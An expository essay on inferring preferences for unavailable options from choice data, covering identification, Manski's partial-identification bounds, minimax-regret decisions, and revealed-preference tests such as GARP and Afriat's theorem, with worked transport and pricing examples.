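# Inferring preferences over unavailable alternatives from restricted choice data

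## The problem: valuing an option that was never on offer

Economists, econometricians and computer scientists often want to know how someone values an option that the person has never been able to choose. Usually the only evidence is a record of choices among other options. For example, the council of a town with roads and buses but no railway might want to know how much residents would value a train. An observer could log the cost and duration of every trip residents make to work by car or bus, for years. San Francisco faced a similar question in the early 1970s when, as the economist Daniel McFadden recalls in Access Magazine, his team forecast ridership on a new rail system before it opened.

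The trip records contain a lot of information about cars and buses, but on their own they contain none about the value of the train, and logging more trips does not help. The proof is short, but we need to define some terms first.

### Preferences, menus and what a choice reveals

A preference is a comparative judgement. A resident prefers driving to the bus if she ranks driving higher, all things considered. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, treats preferences as such judgements and rejects the view that they are only choices. People can rank options they will never face. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, give the example of a person's preferences about what to do if he became emperor of Rome. If preferences were only choices, there would be no fact about how the residents value an unavailable train, so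 there would be nothing to infer.

Utility is a numerical score that represents a preference. If a resident prefers driving to taking the bus, we can score driving 2 and the bus 1, or driving 200 and the bus 1, because only the order matters. Measuring *how much* someone values an option therefore requires another scale, usually money. On that scale, the train's value to a resident is the most she would pay to have it.

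A menu is the set of options a chooser can take on one occasion, such as "drive" and "take the bus" on a Monday morning. A budget set is a menu determined by prices and income. If a resident has $20 a week for travel, and bus rides cost $2 and car trips cost $5, the resident can buy ten bus rides, four car trips, five bus rides and two car trips, or any cheaper combination.

Revealed preference is the inference that a chosen option is at least as good, for the chooser, as every other option on the same menu. A resident who buys five bus rides and two car trips reveals that this mix is at least as good for her as ten bus rides, which would also have cost $20. One purchase can rank a bundle against many others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Preferences* explains that an observer who knows the prices and the purchase can reconstruct the whole budget set, assuming the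 buyer spent all her money.

The inference can fail even when the menu is known. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who receives the files of two job candidates in a pile and picks candidate A, whose file is on top. An observer might conclude that the chooser thinks A is the better candidate, when the chooser ignored the contents and prefers whichever file is on top.

A quantity is identified if the assumptions and unlimited data of the kind at hand would together determine its value. Trip records identify the share of residents who drive to work, but not the share who would take a train if one were available.

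### Declined options and unavailable options

A resident's trip records show zero trips by bus and zero by train, but the two zeros mean different things. The bus was on her menu and she did not take it, so it is a declined option. The train is an unavailable option because it was on none of the observed menus.

Declining puts an upper limit on an option's value relative to what the person took. Suppose driving costs the resident $8 a day and the bus costs $3, and she drives. Write V for what each way of travelling is worth to her in dollars before she pays for it, and assume that a dollar matters equally to her however she travels. Her choice then implies

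V(car) − 8 ≥ V(bus) − 3, so V(bus) ≤ V(car) − 5.

The bus is worth at least $5 a day less to her than the car. Her choices set no lower limit on its value, since she may find the bus slightly too slow or may detest it. They set no limits at all on the train's value, because no menu included a train at any fare. The train could be worth more to her than the car or less than the bus.

The limit also applies only to the option as offered. A resident who turns down an hourly bus might still take one that runs every five minutes. If the town has never run buses that often, the frequent service is also an unavailable option, even if residents are familiar with buses.

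An observer needs a record of the menus as well as the choices to tell the two kinds of zero apart. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) gives the example of supermarket scanner datasets that log the products on the shelf along with the item purchased. Often the menus are not recorded, and *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) warns that the basic revealed-preference argument then fails. People may consider only some of the options open to them, because searching takes effort or because they stick to familiar brands, and their choices then depend on both their preferences and the unrecorded menu. If a resident has never heard of the bus route, the fact that she doesn't ride it puts no upper limit on its value to her.

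### Why every value of the train fits the records

Let x stand for the quantities of the available goods, here bus rides and car trips, and let z stand for the number of train trips. Suppose that a utility function u(x) explains every observed choice: on each occasion the resident took the x with the highest u(x) on her menu. Now pick any function v with v(0) = 0 and form

U(x, z) = u(x) + v(z).

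Every option on every observed menu had z = 0. For each of them, then,

U(x, 0) = u(x) + v(0) = u(x).

The new function U gives every option on every menu the same score as u does, so the highest-scoring option on each menu is unchanged. U therefore explains the observed choices exactly as well as u does, which completes the proof.

The argument doesn't restrict v(z) for any z above zero. The resident could find the train worthless (v(z) = 0), value it highly (v(z) = 50z), or be willing to pay to avoid riding it (v(z) = −50z). The condition v(0) = 0 is harmless because adding a constant to every score doesn't change which is highest. The result also doesn't depend on utility being a sum. Any function U(x, z) that equals u(x) when z is zero fits the records equally well, including functions in which a train would make a car much less useful.

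The same argument applies to the whole town. If each resident has her own u and v, the frequencies of driving and taking the bus do not depend on the v's. But the v's determine how many residents would switch to the train at an affordable fare, so the old records alone are compatible with any share of train riders, from none if the v's are low enough to all if they are high enough.

Environmental economists had studied a close relative of this problem by the 1970s. Freeman (1979), in *Approaches to Measuring Public Goods*, asked when market data can show how people value environmental quality, whose level no individual chooses. Under the heading "A Hopeless Case", he supposed that utility is a sum in which quality appears only in a term of its own. A change in quality then affects people's welfare but not how they trade one market good against another, so their purchases stay the same. Freeman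 noted that two of the most commonly used utility functions, the Cobb–Douglas and the constant-elasticity-of-substitution, have this property. An economist who adopts either one for convenience, and includes quality as one more good, cannot learn its value from purchases, whatever the data.

Larson (1992), in *Can Nonuse Value Be Measured from Observable Behavior?*, thought the pessimism was overdone. A change in quality leaves no trace in behavior only if preferences over all market goods are separable from quality and a person changes neither her purchases nor her use of time when quality changes. Larson doubted that such a person's welfare had meaningfully changed. This is a fair reply where quality varies, as the condition of a river or a forest does. It does not apply to the train, because z stayed at zero throughout and no purchase could have responded to it. Freeman makes the corresponding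 point about the environment, that if quality has never changed, we cannot identify its relation to the demand for a private good.

The same gap appears when preferences are only an order, with no numbers attached. Suppose a resident prefers driving (a) to the bus (b) and the bus to cycling (c), and an observer has seen her choose from every menu made up of these options. Leaving ties aside, a new option d can stand in any of four places:

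- d, a, b, c
- a, d, b, c
- a, b, d, c
- a, b, c, d

All four orders produce identical choices from every menu that lacks d. If the resident is offered all four options and her preferences haven't changed, she will choose a or d, never b or c. If she is offered only b and d, she could choose either. Old choices can therefore rule out some behaviour on a new menu without restricting the new option's rank, and methods that put bounds on choices use this fact.

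Choices can fail to reveal how someone ranks two outcomes even when both could easily occur. Rubinstein and Salant describe a game in which two players each pick action a or action b. Both players like matching on a best, matching on b second, and not matching least. The first player's choices can reveal that she prefers matching to not matching, but not that she prefers matching on a to matching on b, because she doesn't control the other player's action and so never gets to choose between those two outcomes.

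### More data and different data

If 30 of 50 surveyed commuters drive, the estimate for the town is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Surveying 5,000 would cut the margin to about 1.4 points, because this uncertainty comes from a lack of data. But uncertainty about the train would be the same after 5,000 interviews about car and bus trips as after 50, because data on those trips don't identify preferences for the train.

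Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, used a thought experiment to separate identification problems from those caused by limited data. Suppose the observer knows the exact probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample can provide. Whatever remains unknown is then a problem of identification. His main illustration was a market in which the demand and supply curves both shift from period to period, and the observer sees only the resulting prices and quantities. A prankster who knows both equations adds two-thirds of the demand equation to one-third of the supply equation and presents the result as the demand equation. Every observation satisfies the two true equations, so it also satisfies the false one. As long as the false equation's slope has a plausible sign, no number of observations will show that it is false.

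Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, called two explanations observationally equivalent if they generate the same distribution of observed variables. The functions u(x) + v(z) that share u but differ in v are equivalent in this sense. The identified set contains all values consistent with the data and the assumptions, which for the train means every v with v(0) = 0. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, gives a comparable example of an experimenter who sets the temperature and records an outcome. With enough repetition, the experimenter can learn how the outcome behaves at every temperature the apparatus can reach, but the results alone do not show how it behaves at a million degrees.

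Even the strongest results in revealed-preference theory have this limit. Lewbel notes that classic theorems recover a consumer's indifference curves (the sets of bundles she finds equally good) from her demand functions, which describe what she would buy at any prices and income. In a town without a train, complete demand functions for bus rides and car trips would show how she trades one against the other, but not how she would value a train.

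Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, names stronger assumptions and new kinds of data as the only two remedies. Koopmans's market shows how they can be combined. Suppose the good is a crop, and the observer adds rainfall records and assumes that rain affects supply but has no direct effect on demand. The prankster's mixture now contains rainfall, which a demand equation should not, so the observer can tell that it is not the true demand equation. The true demand equation is now identified, provided that rain does affect supply.

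A strong assumption would be that the town's residents value a minute or a dollar saved on a train exactly as they do on a bus, and care about nothing else. The train's value would then follow from its timetable and fare. A weaker assumption may leave a range of possible values. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) surveys methods that report such ranges for choices from unobserved menus.

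Koopmans and Reiersol insisted that assumptions should come from prior knowledge of the subject or from simplicity, and never from the wish to identify a quantity the researcher cares about. This matters especially here because an assumption that only selects one v from the many leaves every prediction about the old menus unchanged, so no test on the old records could reject it.

The other remedy is to add the train to the options residents choose from. The council could run a trial service, or hold a referendum on a railway and the tax to pay for it. Freeman points out that a single vote shows only whether a majority preferred that proposal to the status quo, though votes in many towns on different proposals would show more. The council could also ask residents what they would pay. Freeman worries that respondents lose nothing by answering a hypothetical question wrongly, so they have little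 reason to work out an accurate answer.

The methods below are roughly in order of how much they assume, from those that require only consistent choice to those that specify in detail what makes an option valuable.

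## How assumptions narrow what remains unknown

An observer can assume nothing about an unavailable option, assume enough to fix its value exactly, or make one of many assumptions of intermediate strength. Since the late 1980s the econometrician Charles Manski has developed a method for working out what each assumption allows the observer to conclude. The method starts from the data alone and adds assumptions one at a time, which shows how much of the conclusion depends on each.

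### Worst-case bounds

One of Manski's early examples, which *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* retells, concerns people who were homeless on a certain date. A researcher wants to know what share of them have a home six months later, but interviewers can find only part of the original sample. Suppose they find 80% of it, and 90% of the people they find have a home. Score each person 1 if she has a home and 0 if she doesn't, so that the share with a home is the average score. Manski splits this average into an observed part and an unobserved part:

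overall average = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × m = 0.72 + 0.2m,

where m is the average among the people the interviewers did not find. The interviews contain no information about m, but an average of zeros and ones cannot be below 0 or above 1. Setting m to 0 gives an overall average of 0.72, and setting it to 1 gives 0.92. Every value in between is also possible, so the identified set runs from 0.72 to 0.92. Economists call these limits worst-case bounds.

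The width of the range, 0.2, is the share of people who are missing. Interviewing ten times as many people would not narrow it if a fifth of them still went missing. Researchers often avoid reporting a range by assuming that the missing people resemble the ones they found, which sets m to 0.9 and gives a single answer of 0.9. They cannot check this assumption against the interviews, because it concerns only people nobody interviewed. But it could easily be false, for example if people with a home are easier to trace than people without one.

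The same arithmetic applies to choices people never had the chance to make. In a town with no train, the observed share is 0 and the missing share is 1, so the proportion of residents who would ride a train is m. The bounds on that proportion are 0 and 1 at any sample size.

Worst-case bounds on an average also require the outcome to have a lowest and a highest possible value. Dollar values have no natural maximum, so a few missing people with enormous values could raise the average without limit. The median is more robust. If 80% of the values are observed, the median of the whole population must lie between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the observed values, however extreme the missing ones are. If all the values are missing, the data don't restrict either the median or the average.

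### Four assumptions about one offer

Suppose the council pays residents $5 for each day they leave the car at home, and 30% accept. It has never offered $10, and we want to know what share would accept that. A resident accepts if the payment is worth more to her than avoiding the expense and inconvenience of a day without the car, so we need the share of residents who value avoiding these at less than $10. We treat the 30% as exact to set sampling error aside.

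| Assumption | Share who would accept $10 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 |
| Acceptance never falls as the payment rises | 0.3 to 1 |
| Acceptance never falls, and rises by at most 0.02 per dollar | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Acceptance rises in a straight line, by 0.01 per dollar | 0.35 |

With no assumption, the 30% who accept $5 are irrelevant, because a record of choices at $5 contains no choices at $10.

The assumption that acceptance never falls as the payment rises is an example of monotonicity. It is well supported here because a resident who gives up her car for $5 should also do so for $10 if she prefers more money to less. Monotonicity lets the observer use data from one offer to put an informative bound on acceptance of another, even one nobody has received. In this case it gives only a lower bound, because $10 is more than any payment the council has tried.

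If the untested option lies between two tested ones, monotonicity puts both a lower and an upper bound on its outcome. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, uses the example of cancer drugs, for which large trials commonly compare no drug with the highest dose patients can tolerate. Suppose 20% of patients are free of disease without the drug and 60% at the full dose. If a larger dose never makes the drug less effective, between 20% and 60% would be free of disease at the untested half dose.

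The third assumption adds a limit on slope of 0.02 per dollar. Going from $5 to $10 can then raise acceptance by at most 5 × 0.02 = 0.1, so the upper bound falls to 0.4. A particular limit on slope is much harder to justify than monotonicity. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, used 14 randomized trials of job-training programs to bound the effect of such a program on young Germans. They assumed that the effects in two populations differ by at most a constant times the distance between the populations' characteristics, such as age, gender and the unemployment rate. An earlier analysis of the same trials had set the constant at 0.025, but at that value the ranges from the different trials had no point in common, so they raised it to 0.25. Data from several settings can thus show that a limit is too tight, but the council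 cannot make this check because it has only one observation, at $5.

The straight line gives 0.3 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.35. The council could estimate the slope if it had also offered $1 and found that 26% accepted. But even if acceptance rose in a straight line from $1 to $5, it could level off or jump before $10. *Recent Developments in Partial Identification* (Kline and Tamer, 2022) describes a similar problem in linear models. If two explanatory variables have always moved together, the data can determine every prediction within the observed range while leaving predictions outside it undetermined.

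If economists assume that people choose consistently, they can also bound what one consumer would buy at new prices or how a population would choose from new menus.

### The law of decreasing credibility

Each narrower range in the table requires the council to make stronger assumptions. In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, Manski (2003) describes the law of decreasing credibility: "the credibility of inference decreases with the strength of ..."

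Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls the law a principle and says that it treats credibility as ordinal, without prescribing how to assess it. Despite its name, the law is not an empirical regularity. When one assumption implies another, it follows from elementary probability. For example, if acceptance rises in a straight line by 0.01 per dollar, then it also never falls and never rises by more than 0.02 per dollar. The straight-line assumption therefore can't be more probable than the weaker one, though the two could be equally probable.

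A stronger claim cannot be more probable than a weaker claim it entails, even when the stronger claim is much more elegant. *The Simplicity of Physical Laws* (2022) compares Einstein's equation for general relativity with a rival theory that allows every spacetime the equation allows, plus a few arbitrary extra ones. Einstein's theory is simpler, but it cannot be more probable, because the rival is true whenever Einstein's theory is.

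Many pairs of assumptions cannot be ordered this way. If the council assumes only that acceptance changes by at most 0.02 per dollar, in either direction, the share accepting $10 lies between 0.2 and 0.4. If it assumes only monotonicity, the share lies between 0.3 and 1. Neither assumption implies the other, so the law cannot be used to rank them. Someone who has studied similar programs might find the slope limit more believable, even though it gives a range less than a third as wide.

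The law also doesn't specify how much credibility a stronger assumption loses, and sometimes the loss is close to zero. Manski's example is an ideal randomized experiment. If a lottery decides which residents are offered $5 and which are offered $10, the council can assume that the two groups would have responded alike to the same offer. This assumption is strong enough to identify the exact share who would accept $10, and it is credible because the lottery assigned the offers. But this works only because some residents are actually offered $10. Randomizing bus fares would not support a comparable assumption about a train that no resident has been offered.

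Outside such experiments, people can reasonably disagree about which assumptions to accept. Manski describes credibility as "a property of an assumption and the person contemplating it". He recommends reporting results first under assumptions that almost everyone accepts, then under stronger ones, so that readers can stop at the first assumption they don't believe. *Partial Identification in Econometrics* (Tamer, 2010) also describes the reverse procedure, starting with a complete model and relaxing its doubtful assumptions to see how much the answer changes. Tamer is more sympathetic than Manski to complete models, which he thinks can advance research when they rest on widely accepted economic principles. But he adds that they can mislead, because a precise result is of little use if it ignores the chance that the model is wrong.

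### Incredible certitude

Manski criticizes economists for routinely publishing exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions, a practice he calls "incredible certitude". One form is wishful extrapolation, as when an economist announces that 35% of residents would accept $10 without evidence for the straight-line assumption. If a second economist assumes a slope of 0.02 and announces 40%, the two predictions contradict each other because their assumptions differ, which Manski calls dueling certitudes. Reporting a range of 30% to 40% would have shown what the two economists agree on.

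Manski attributes the practice to incentives, since other scientists reward strong and novel findings and the public rewards simple analyses that end in a clear recommendation. He also blames a respectable tradition in the philosophy of science that advises choosing the simplest theory that fits the evidence. The economist Milton Friedman held that a choice among theories that fit equally well must be partly arbitrary, but that simplicity and fruitfulness should guide it. Manski objects that Friedman never explained why a scientist must choose one theory when she could report what each predicts.

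Some economists respond to doubts about assumptions by changing the question. They look for a group whose circumstances changed almost at random and estimate a policy's effect on that group. Supporters credit this approach with a "credibility revolution" in economics. Manski replies that the group is often not the one a new policy would affect, so these researchers "sacrifice relevance for certitude". For example, even a precise and credible estimate of what residents would pay for a faster bus may not answer the council's question about the train.

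### Making decisions with a range

The obvious complaint about Manski's method, that its bounds are often too wide to be useful, is older than the method. In 1954 the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey reviewed Alfred Kinsey's survey of male sexual behavior and suggested calculating the largest error that missing responses could cause. Cochran later played down the idea because the figures it produced were too large to be useful.

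The complaint has some force. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* shows that worst-case bounds on the average effect of switching from one treatment to another always include zero, so the data alone never establish whether the switch helps or harms. In the town, raising the payment from $5 to $10 could lower acceptance by as much as 0.3 or raise it by as much as 0.7.

Kline and Tamer answer that a wide range is still more informative than declining to study the question because no exact answer is available. A stronger reply is that a decision may not require an exact answer. Suppose each car left at home is worth $20 a day to the town in reduced congestion. At $5, 30 of every 100 residents accept, and the town gains a net $15 from each, or $450 a day. At $10, the net gain is only $10 each. If between 30% and 40% would accept $10, the total is between $300 and $400 a day, so the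 council should keep paying $5 even though it doesn't know the exact acceptance rate at $10.

If the council assumes only monotonicity, the share could be anywhere from 30% to 100%, and which policy is better depends on where in that range it falls. Decision theorists have proposed rules for such cases. Under the maximin rule, the council would pick the policy with the best worst-case payoff. Under the minimax-regret rule, it would pick the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the difference between a policy's payoff and that of the best policy in the same circumstances.

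| Policy | Payoff if 30% would accept $10 | Payoff if everyone would accept $10 | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep paying $5 | $450 | $450 | $450 | $550 |
| Pay $10 | $300 | $1,000 | $300 | $150 |

Maximin favors keeping the $5 payment, because its worst case is $450, compared with $300 for the $10 payment. Minimax regret favors $10, because by switching the council could lose at most $150 but could gain as much as $550. As Christensen and colleagues show, with two options minimax regret amounts to comparing the largest possible gain from switching with the largest possible loss.

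Manski computed minimax-regret doses for drugs and found that a clinician following the rule would sometimes choose a dose no trial had tested. Higbee (2022), in *Policy Learning with New Treatments*, takes the same approach to untried treatments, using assumptions about the shape of the response to bound their effects and minimax regret to choose among them.

Even wide bounds matter, because the recommendation depends on the extremes. The $550 in the table comes from the case where every resident accepts $10, which hardly anyone would expect. If the council were sure that no more than 60% would accept, the largest possible gain from switching would be $150, equal to the largest possible loss. With any lower ceiling, minimax regret would favor keeping the $5 payment.

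A council could avoid relying on extremes by assigning probabilities to the possible acceptance rates. If it considered every rate from 30% to 100% equally likely, the expected rate would be 65% and paying $10 would yield $650 on average. If it thought rates near 35% were much more likely, it would keep paying $5. Christensen and colleagues point out that more data normally corrects a poor initial guess, but never changes the relative probabilities of possibilities that fit the data equally well. The council's decision would therefore still depend on its initial probabilities, however many residents it observed at $5.

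Manski (2026) argues that philosophers of science have overlooked this kind of decision-making, although they have long discussed underdetermination, in which the evidence fits several theories, and inductive risk, the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner wrote in 1953 that any account of scientific method must include scientists accepting or rejecting hypotheses. Manski replies that a decision-maker can keep every credible theory that fits the evidence and choose the policy whose largest regret across those theories is smallest. He and two coauthors applied this method to climate policy, treating several credible climate models as each possibly correct instead of averaging their forecasts. Manski acknowledges that the method covers only theories someone has thought of, and that the resulting choice is reasonable but not provably the best.

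If the council can treat residents differently, minimax regret also recommends a mixture when some options have never been offered. The share receiving $10 is 550 / (550 + 150), or about 79%, which reduces the largest possible regret from $150 to about $118. Manski has found this advice controversial when the treatments are for people, because it treats identical people differently. He answers that everyone has the same chance of each treatment beforehand, though he accepts that the outcomes are unequal. If the council chooses the recipients by lottery, the mixture is also a randomized experiment. Once the first residents have responded to the $10 offer, the council can estimate the acceptance rate directly and adjust the shares.

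## Bounds on one consumer's choices at new prices

An economist who knows what a consumer bought at some prices can bound what she would buy at others by assuming only that she is consistent, meaning that she has a single, unchanging ranking of bundles and always buys the best one she can afford. The economist does not need to assume that her demand curve is a straight line or that its slope is limited.

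Suppose the cost of buses and cars in the town changes from week to week, and we record one resident's travel.

| Week | Price of a bus ride | Price of a car trip | Budget | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | $10 | 6 bus rides, 2 car trips |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | $10 | 2 bus rides, 6 car trips |
| 3 | $1 | $1 | $8 | not yet known |

We want to predict how many bus rides she will take in week 3. The pair (6, 2) means six bus rides and two car trips, and we allow fractions of a trip to keep the arithmetic simple.

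### Testing for consistency

Let p_t stand for the prices in week t, x_t for the bundle she bought, and p_t·x for the cost of any bundle x at those prices. The bundle x_t is directly revealed preferred to x_s if

p_t·x_s ≤ p_t·x_t,

because she could have afforded x_s and bought x_t. If x_s would have cost strictly less, she strictly prefers x_t, since she could have bought x_s and spent the change on a little more of everything. These comparisons also form chains. If she prefers x_1 to x_2 and x_2 to x_3, then x_1 is revealed preferred to x_3 even if she never had to choose between them.

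The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if x_t is revealed preferred to x_s, directly or through a chain of comparisons, then x_s is not strictly and directly revealed preferred to x_t.

The resident's purchases satisfy GARP. Each bundle would have cost $14 in the other week, so she never chose one when she could have afforded the other. A neighbor who bought (2, 4) in week 1 and (4, 2) in week 2 would violate GARP. Each week he spent $10 on one bundle when the other would have cost $8, so he would have to strictly prefer each to the other.

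In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that passing this test is enough. Afriat's theorem, as *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) states it, is that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function explains all of them. Both conditions are equivalent to a third, that we can find a number U_t and a positive number λ_t for each week such that, for every pair of weeks s and t,

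U_s ≤ U_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t).

These are the Afriat inequalities. U_t is the utility of the bundle she bought in week t, and λ_t is the utility of an extra dollar that week. The term p_t·(x_s − x_t) is how much more x_s would have cost than x_t. U_s can therefore exceed U_t by at most this extra cost times λ_t. If x_s would have been cheaper, the term is negative and x_s must have lower utility than x_t. A computer can check the inequalities quickly because they are linear in the unknowns, U_t and λ_t.

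"Well-behaved" here means that utility is continuous, rises with every good, and is concave, so that the average of two bundles has at least the average of their utilities. Crawford and Polisson (2016) point out in *Demand Analysis with Partially Observed Prices* that these properties place no extra restrictions on a finite set of purchases. If any utility function without a point of complete satisfaction explains the purchases, then so does one with all three properties. The theorem has to exclude complete satisfaction because a consumer who was indifferent between all bundles could buy anything.

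### Varian's support set

Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to forecast demand with the same test. The method is to add a bundle on the new budget line to the consumer's record, as if she had bought it, and check whether the longer record satisfies GARP. The bundles that pass form the support set.

In week 3 the resident can buy b bus rides and 8 − b car trips. Both old bundles cost exactly $8 at the new prices, so whatever she buys is revealed preferred to both. GARP then requires that the new bundle would not have been cheaper, in either earlier week, than what she bought:

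- Week 1: b + 2(8 − b) ≥ 10, so b ≤ 6.
- Week 2: 2b + (8 − b) ≥ 10, so b ≥ 2.

She will therefore take between two and six bus rides. Seven bus rides and one car trip, (7, 1), would have cost $9 in week 1, when she spent $10 on (6, 2), so she must strictly prefer (6, 2) to (7, 1). She can also afford (6, 2) in week 3, so she would be inconsistent if she bought (7, 1) then.

The bounds cannot be tightened without further assumptions, because for each number of bus rides from two to six, some utility function fits both purchases and predicts that number. Afriat's proof shows how to build such functions. Each week t gives a bundle x the score U_t + λ_t p_t·(x − x_t), and the bundle's utility is the lower of its two scores. If both λ's are 1, U_1 is 0 and U_2 is c, the Afriat inequalities hold for any c from −4 to 4. A bundle on the new budget line with b bus rides has scores 6 − b and c + b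 − 2. The lower score is highest when the two are equal, at b = 4 − c/2, so the predicted number of rides falls from six to two as c rises from −4 to 4. The purchases don't favor the midpoint, four, over any other number in this range.

Predictions for several new budgets must be consistent with each other as well as with the record. Suppose we also want to forecast a week in which a bus ride costs $3, a car trip costs $2 and the resident has $20. If we consider each week separately, the record allows (3, 5) in the $8 week and (6, 1) in the $20 week. But the two choices together would be inconsistent. In the $8 week (6, 1) would cost only $7, and in the $20 week (3, 5) would cost only $19, so she would strictly prefer each bundle to the other. *Mutually Consistent Revealed Preference Demand Predictions* (Adams, 2020) shows how to impose consistency on all the predictions together. This is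 harder to compute because the set of acceptable combinations can have gaps.

### Tighter bounds from expansion paths

The two old bundles were informative because each happened to cost exactly $8 at the new prices. If the resident had $20 to spend at those prices, both bundles would cost much less than her budget, and any number of bus rides from 0 to 20 would be consistent with GARP.

Blundell, Browning and Crawford (2008), in *Best Nonparametric Bounds on Demand Responses*, get around this with expansion paths, which show what a consumer would buy at each level of spending while prices stay fixed. Suppose we know that the resident always buys three bus rides per car trip at week 1's prices, and three car trips per bus ride at week 2's. With $25 to spend, she would have bought (15, 5) in week 1 and (5, 15) in week 2, each of which costs $20 at the new prices. Repeating the earlier calculation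 with these bundles gives between 5 and 15 bus rides.

In general, the economist finds the point where each path crosses the new budget line. If the bundle at that point costs y_t at the old prices p_t, the new bundle q must satisfy p_t·q ≥ y_t for every t. A bundle lower on the path gives a weaker limit, and a higher one gives no limit by itself because it is unaffordable on the new budget. The method assumes that each budget leads to a single choice and that people never buy less of a good when they have more to spend.

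Economists rarely see one household at many levels of spending. Instead, they use households that faced the same prices with different budgets, and assume that poorer households would buy what richer ones do if they had as much to spend. The "consumer" is then a typical household at each budget, which hides differences in taste among households that spend the same amount.

In an earlier working paper with the same title, Blundell, Browning and Crawford (2005) applied the method to the British Family Expenditure Survey from 1975 to 1999, which gave them 25 sets of prices, one per year. The sample contained 40,731 households, all couples with children and a car, and the goods were food, other nondurables and services. The economists varied the price of food in steps, up to 10% above and below a central value, and computed bounds at each step.

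The bounds on quantities were tight near prices that households had faced. If food became 1% cheaper than in 1985, a household at the 25th percentile of spending would buy between 0% and about 1% more of it, and one at the 75th percentile would buy between 0% and about 3% more. But even these bounds leave much unknown about how strongly people respond to prices. At the 75th percentile, the response could be anywhere from zero to about three times the size of the price cut, and the difference would matter to a government planning a food tax.

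The bounds became too wide to be useful farther from observed prices. They could not rule out that households would stop buying food altogether if its price rose by more than 5%. This is implausible because people need to eat, but GARP doesn't include that information.

Data from another set of prices can narrow the bounds only if the budget line through its crossing point cuts the existing support set. In the resident's $8 week, suppose we learn that she would buy (4, 4) with $20 if bus rides cost $3 and car trips $2. The new bundle must then satisfy 3b + 2(8 − b) ≥ 20, so b ≥ 4, and the range shrinks from 2–6 to 4–6. With three or more goods, prices very close to the new ones can fail to narrow the bounds even when distant prices do.

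The bounds in the 2008 article were not always the best possible, despite its title. They compare the new bundle with each path only where the path crosses the new budget line, so they don't use chains. *Sharp for SARP* (Blundell, Browning and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with three goods. At prices (3, 2, 4) and a budget of 15, the original bounds allow the bundle A = (1, 2, 2). But suppose the consumer's paths include B = (2.3, 2.05, 1) at prices (2, 4, 3) and C = (2, 1, 2) at prices (4, 3, 2).

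- B costs exactly 15 at the new prices, so if she buys A, then A is at least as good as B.
- B cost her 15.8 when C would have cost 14, so she strictly prefers B to C.
- C cost her 15 when A would have cost 14, so she strictly prefers C to A.

These comparisons form a cycle, so a consistent consumer would not buy A. Chains can improve on direct comparisons only when there are at least three goods, and the improvement may be small in practice. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (2024) cites several cases in which using chains did not significantly improve the bounds.

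### When purchases are inconsistent

Real purchases often violate GARP, which is a serious objection to these methods. Adding a purchase to an inconsistent record can't make it consistent, so a single violation leaves Varian's support set empty and the method makes no prediction.

The British data had this problem, so Blundell and his coauthors looked for the smallest adjustments to the estimated quantities that would remove every contradiction, then checked whether sampling error could explain adjustments of that size. Some adjustment always works, since a household that bought the same bundle every year would never contradict itself, so the test depends on the adjustment's size. Food purchases needed an increase of around 15% at the start of the period and almost none by 1980. The early adjustments were too large to be sampling error, and they followed a steady trend, which the economists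 interpreted as a shift in tastes away from food. From 1980 onward the data did not reject consistency (p = 0.16), and using only those years widened the bounds modestly near the center of the price range.

This repair is reasonable, but it shows how much the method depends on tastes staying fixed. A longer record includes more prices, which should tighten the bounds, but tastes also have more time to change.

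Another response is to measure how inconsistent the purchases are. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) lists at least five such measures besides its own. The best known is Afriat's efficiency index. For a given fraction e, x_t counts as revealed preferred to x_s only if x_s would have cost at most e times what the consumer spent on x_t. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. For the neighbor who spent $10 when the other bundle cost $8, it is 0.8. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) defines the Houtman–Maks index as the largest share of the observations that are consistent with one another. For the neighbor, this is one half.

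The money pump index measures how much a trader could earn from the inconsistency. The trader could buy (4, 2) for $8 at week 1's prices and sell it to the neighbor for $10 at week 2's, then do the reverse with (2, 4). The profit is $4, or 20% of the neighbor's total spending of $20.

These measures can disagree. Suppose a shopper buys (5, 2) at prices (5, 4) and (2, 5) at prices (4, 4). At the first prices she spent 33 when the other bundle cost 30, and at the second both bundles cost 28. These choices violate GARP, but setting e even slightly below 1 removes the second comparison and so the contradiction. Afriat's index is therefore 1, the same as for a perfectly consistent shopper. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) identifies this flaw and notes that money-pump measures avoid it. Here the trader's profit would be 3 out of the 61 she spent, or about 5%.

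Tolerating inconsistency also weakens predictions. If we set e to 0.9 for the resident's two recorded weeks, the limits become b + 2(8 − b) ≥ 9 and 2b + (8 − b) ≥ 9, and the range for week 3 widens from 2–6 bus rides to 1–7. If we allow the same inefficiency in week 3, she no longer reveals a preference for her new bundle over the old ones, and any number from zero to eight is possible.

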